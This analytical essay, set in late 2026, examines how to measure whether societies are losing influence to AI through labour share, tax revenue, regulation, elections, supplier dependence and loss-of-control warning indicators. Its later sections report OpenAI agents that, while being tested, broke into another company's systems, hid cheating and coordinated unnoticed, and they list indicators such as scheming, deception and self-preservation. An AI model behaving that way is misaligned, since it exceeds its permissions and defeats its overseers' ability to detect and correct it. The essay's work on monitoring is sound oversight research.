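Evidence that people are losing influence over their society has to come from indirect measures such as wages, taxes, company conduct and votes. This is because nobody can switch off a country's AI agents for a few days to find out whether it still copes without them, as a bank can with its own, and a society has no board whose decisions an auditor could follow. The indirect measures all change for reasons unrelated to AI as well.

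### More AI, with more influence or less

How much people use AI is an obvious but ambiguous measure of lost control, because it combines uses that give people influence with uses that take it away. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this criticism of many proposed measures.

Suppose a town council asks residents about a plan to build on a meadow. Previously, 40 people wrote letters, and a planning officer read them all. Now 4,000 people send letters drafted by AI, and the council uses AI to summarise them. If councillors learn from the summary that the meadow floods every few winters, residents have gained influence, including many who would never have written before. If councillors read only that "residents raised environmental concerns", the 4,000 have had less influence than the 40 who wrote before. A survey of AI use would show the same increase in both cases.

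The essay suggests interviewing users about whether they feel disempowered and testing overseers with cases they ought to reject. A researcher could adapt the second idea by sending a letter that contains a decisive fact and checking whether the fact reaches the councillors. That would be much better evidence than asking residents how they feel, since Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to like the conversations most likely to disempower them. One commenter on the essay adds that planted cases can miss failures caused by incentives, as when an official spots a problem but fears liability for acting on it.

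Economic growth makes the loss harder to see. In a hypothetical country, workers receive 57% of all income and owners of capital receive the rest. The government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 10%. Over some years, AI makes the economy 30% larger, while the workers' share of income falls to 47%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Wages | 57 | 61 | +7% |
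| Tax revenue | 18.6 | 22.2 | +19% |
| Workers' share of income | 57% | 47% | −10 points |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 77% | 69% | −8 points |

Workers, owners and the treasury all have more money than before. Only the last two rows show any sign of relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of an economy's income that people receive for working. It matters for people's influence because employers have to listen to workers they need, and because most people's power as customers comes from their wages.

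In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of American employees made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that workers, businesses and others earn. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. Their share peaked at about 58% in 1970. With domestic income now about $33 trillion a year, the fall since that peak is worth about $2.8 trillion a year.

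Labor's share of income began to fall in the 1970s and fell faster in the 2000s, before companies used AI, so AI cannot explain that decline. Economists point to cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, the rise of very large and productive companies, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Part of the fall comes from accounting, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their pay as business profits, and the Commerce Department counts it as profits rather than wages.

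AI may have more to do with the past few years. Domestic corporate profits rose 23.4% in the year to the third quarter and reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. The AI boom accounts for much of the profit at technology companies, which employ few people. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis says AI can do some tasks that used to command high salaries, so it could lower labour's share even if everyone keeps a job.

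Economists at the New York Fed are less inclined to see anything new in the falling labour share. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles those in earlier recoveries. It also finds that the decline between 2019 and 2024 happened within industries, and that shifts of output towards industries with low labour shares contributed little or nothing. This is evidence against blaming the growth of technology companies. However, the study used only 14 broad sectors, each containing very different firms, and its breakdown does not cover the profits of 2026. A separate government measure of the labour share, which covers nonfarm businesses and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay, stood at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest level since 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity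 rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

The speed at which labour's share of domestic income falls is more informative than whether it crosses the symbolic 50% line. Since 1970 the share has fallen by an average of 0.15 percentage points a year. A fall of one point a year for three years, with no recession or accounting change to explain it, would be nearly seven times as fast and should cause alarm. But labour's share measures income and is an imperfect guide to influence. It includes a chief executive's salary but leaves out the dividends in a nurse's pension fund.

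Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects that if the share keeps falling sharply, "politics start to push back". He may be right, but the share has been falling for half a century and no political response has yet reversed the decline.

### Public revenue from work

The share of revenue that comes from taxes on work shows how much a government's budget depends on people having jobs. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* puts that share at about two-thirds of American federal revenue, while *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, puts it at about three-quarters.

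If AI takes jobs, a government could run short of money. The think tank ITIF (2026) considers this unlikely. It calculates that American tax revenue would drop below the previous year's level only if labour's share of income fell from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and that economic growth would make up the loss a year later. But a government can collect more each year and still fall behind its costs, because it has to support people who lose their jobs and raise its employees' pay to compete with industries that AI has made more productive.

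RAND simulated the loss of a tenth of all jobs. If the workers found no new ones and a few AI companies charged monopoly prices, taxes on labour would fall by 1.5% of GDP while business taxes would rise by only 0.2%. The Economist estimated that a ten-point fall in labour's share of income could more than double Italy's budget deficit, while Australia and South Korea, which tax capital more heavily, would fare fairly well.

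A government could keep its revenue but stop needing its workers. If Congress taxed AI companies enough to replace all the lost payroll tax, the budget would be safe, but the government would have less reason to care whether people worked. The share of revenue that comes from work would fall equally whether Congress had protected the public in time or had stopped depending on it, so telling the two apart would require looking at how the government spent the money.

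A fall in taxes on work to below half of government revenue would be a sensible trigger for closer study, because the government could then lose all of those taxes and still collect most of its revenue. The fall alone would not prove anything, since businesses paid roughly half of federal taxes in 1950 and still needed workers to make a profit. It becomes alarming if labour's share of income is also dropping quickly. Taxes on spending would then help only for a time. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that advanced AI could eventually erode human consumption as a tax base too.

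### Whether laws change what companies do

A good test of whether governments can steer AI companies is whether a law has made a company do something burdensome that it would not have done anyway. The number of AI laws is a weak indicator by comparison. OpenAI's two-week pause in July doesn't pass the test, because no law required it. A fine doesn't pass either if the company pays it without changing its behaviour.

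The European Union will soon provide a fairly good test of whether a government can still steer AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about complying. These companies seemed unlikely to publish without pressure, so the number that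 have done so by August 2027 would help show whether the Commission's powers work. Copyright lawsuits also push them to publish, which makes the result slightly harder to interpret.

The EU's older digital laws suggest that it can change the conduct of very large companies, but slowly. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favour its other services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Act's duties had applied to Google since March 2024, 30 months earlier. If the AI Act also took 30 months to change conduct, METR's time horizon would grow about 320-fold over that period at its current rate. American states also spent years in litigation before one of the largest social media companies settled with 47 of them for up to $17.1 billion and agreed to major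 changes to protect young users, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed how much the new AI laws still miss. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A court may also have to decide whether the Act covers models that are still in testing, as OpenAI's were. Some lawyers think it does not, but a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says it applies once a model gets out of testing and affects the EU market.

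California had passed its own law, SB 53, in 2025. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). But the law did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls the narrower coverage a mistake. In November the state proposed further legislation, including ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If the legislature closes the gap in its law before the next incident, it will have shown that it can still correct course.

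It would be alarming if a law had been in force for two years, the regulator knew of violations, and no company had changed anything because of the law. The AI laws in Europe and California are too new to have failed that badly.

### Whether elections change AI policy

Voting is the most direct way for most people to change AI policy on purpose. To test whether it works, one would compare policy after an election with what the losing side would have done. It doesn't matter whether voters want more AI rules or fewer, since those who choose fewer and get fewer are also steering.

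In November 2026 the Democrats won back control of Congress. Anger about the cost of living contributed to their wins, and the president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, so they would probably have gained seats even if no voter had heard of AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well, while those backed by the industry did poorly. Liz Shuler, president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, read a lot into the result when she called it a mandate to build an economy that works for workers, as reported in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

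The election is therefore strong evidence that American voters can still replace their lawmakers, but only weak evidence that they can change AI policy. The new Congress, which takes over in January 2027, may not settle whether they can. Its bills need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so divided government, rather than AI companies' influence, could cause a deadlock. A clearer test may have to wait until one party holds both Congress and the presidency. It would be alarming if a party campaigned on AI rules, won the power to pass them, and still could not do so because the companies threatened to withdraw essential services or because nobody in government understood the systems well enough to write the rules.

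### Whether a government can do without a supplier

The bank's switch-off test also works for a public service. Suppose a pensions agency could manage for 30 days without its AI model but would need 90 days to move to another. The supplier could raise its price because the agency could not keep running long enough to replace it. A law that let the agency repeat the previous month's payments for up to three months would give it time to switch, without any new technology.

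A government could make the same comparison for benefits, tax collection, emergency calls and hospital records, then count the services that would fail if a particular company withdrew. Even one failure would be alarming if it affected emergency calls. Several failures at once would be worse than the same failures spread over a year, because the services would compete for the same few engineers. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which created an accidental trial of this kind. The time each agency took to replace Claude would be better evidence than any estimate, but it would not show what would happen if the agencies lost access to all the frontier laboratories at once.

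Governments can fail this test without using any AI, as the British Post Office did with its Horizon accounting software. Failing therefore shows dependence, and an auditor would have to find out how much of it came from AI.

### Warning systems that watch the AI

Other researchers watch what AI systems do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list behaviours that would signal trouble and then record each time someone observes one. Their seven indicators are:

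- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- acts of self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that the designers did not intend
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

The warning level is 0 when nobody has observed any of these indicators. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 isolated incidents occur in real use. Level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

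The July break-in, five months after the report came out, shows that the levels need more precise definitions. OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems without permission, tried to hide their cheating and coordinated with one another unnoticed. That could count as three indicators in one case, along with concealment and harm, which suggests level 4. But the agents were being tested, and the description of level 4 also includes widespread incidents in real use. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about the level, and a government that had tied emergency powers to it would have had to argue about definitions during an emergency.

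Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose looking for signs of a loss of control in public sources, so that outsiders don't have to rely on AI laboratories. After interviewing 14 experts, they list 12 kinds of trace. These include conversations that users post online, signs that an AI system has copied itself to new servers, and traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. They accept that public sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence is in company logs, and an AI model that runs on its owner's computers leaves few public traces.

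Both approaches could miss a society that loses influence while its AI behaves perfectly. In a hypothetical country, no AI system ever lies or exceeds its permissions. Firms ask AI to cut their wage bills, ministries ask it to handle claims with fewer staff, and parties ask it which promises will win votes. It does all of this well. Twenty years later, the country would still be at level 0 on the seven indicators, even though workers receive only a quarter of its income and no ministry could function for a week without its AI supplier.

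Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system escapes its limits, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over their power to decide. They compare the second to how Soviet citizens gave up control over property and speech to the Communist Party bit by bit. But their indicators describe how AI behaves, and so are much better suited to detecting an escape than a handover.

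Experts in the study by Bollinger and colleagues reported that people check useful agents less and less and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Detecting this requires monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. One of the 12 traces, which consists of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, could help. For example, these records would show that a ministry had stopped paying to train caseworkers and had renewed its AI contract three times without a rival bid, even if the AI had never made a mistake. However, they would not show whether the minister could still overrule the AI.

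A society can also be steering fairly well when the warning level is high. The July incident was a serious failure of control over AI, but OpenAI then paused some of its training, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, and the EU began asking laboratories about their security the following month. A year with no incidents would look calmer but give less evidence that anyone could respond to one.

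### December 2026, read both ways

There is a good case that Americans and Europeans can still correct course. Voters have just replaced the leadership of Congress, where members have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The EU used its new powers within weeks of getting them.

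But very little of this activity has yet changed what frontier laboratories do. As of 4 December, none of the three federal bills had become law. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of its 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance was. The laboratories themselves chose the main changes they made after the July incident.

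A binding federal law would be better evidence than the election was. If, for example, such a law has a 60% chance of passing by the end of 2027 if the country can still steer AI, and a 20% chance if it can't, then someone who starts out 50% confident that it can should move to 75% if the law passes and 33% if it doesn't. The 60% and 20% are guesses. Neither result would be conclusive, because the new Congress could pass a law that changes nothing, or fail to pass one for ordinary political reasons.

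| What to watch | Correction is working if | Correction is failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, by the end of 2027 | It passes binding rules, and a laboratory then delays or changes a model because of them | The bills stall, or their main duties start years later |
| The EU's requests, by August 2027 | Most of the companies publish their summaries, or the Commission penalises those that refuse | Most stay silent and pay no penalty |
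| Labour's share, by the end of 2029 | It steadies, or people gain other income that a later government could not easily take away | It falls by a point a year and nothing replaces the lost wages |
| Essential services, by the end of 2027 | Governments run some of them for a week without their AI supplier | Nobody tries, or a trial fails and nothing changes |

The results will probably be mixed, with Europe doing well on one row and the United States on another. The reason a government acted would also matter. By passing a strict law the month after an AI-driven attack shut down hospitals, Congress would show that it can respond to a disaster. That would be much weaker evidence that it can respond to a slow fall in wages or a growing dependence on one supplier, because there is no single day when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.
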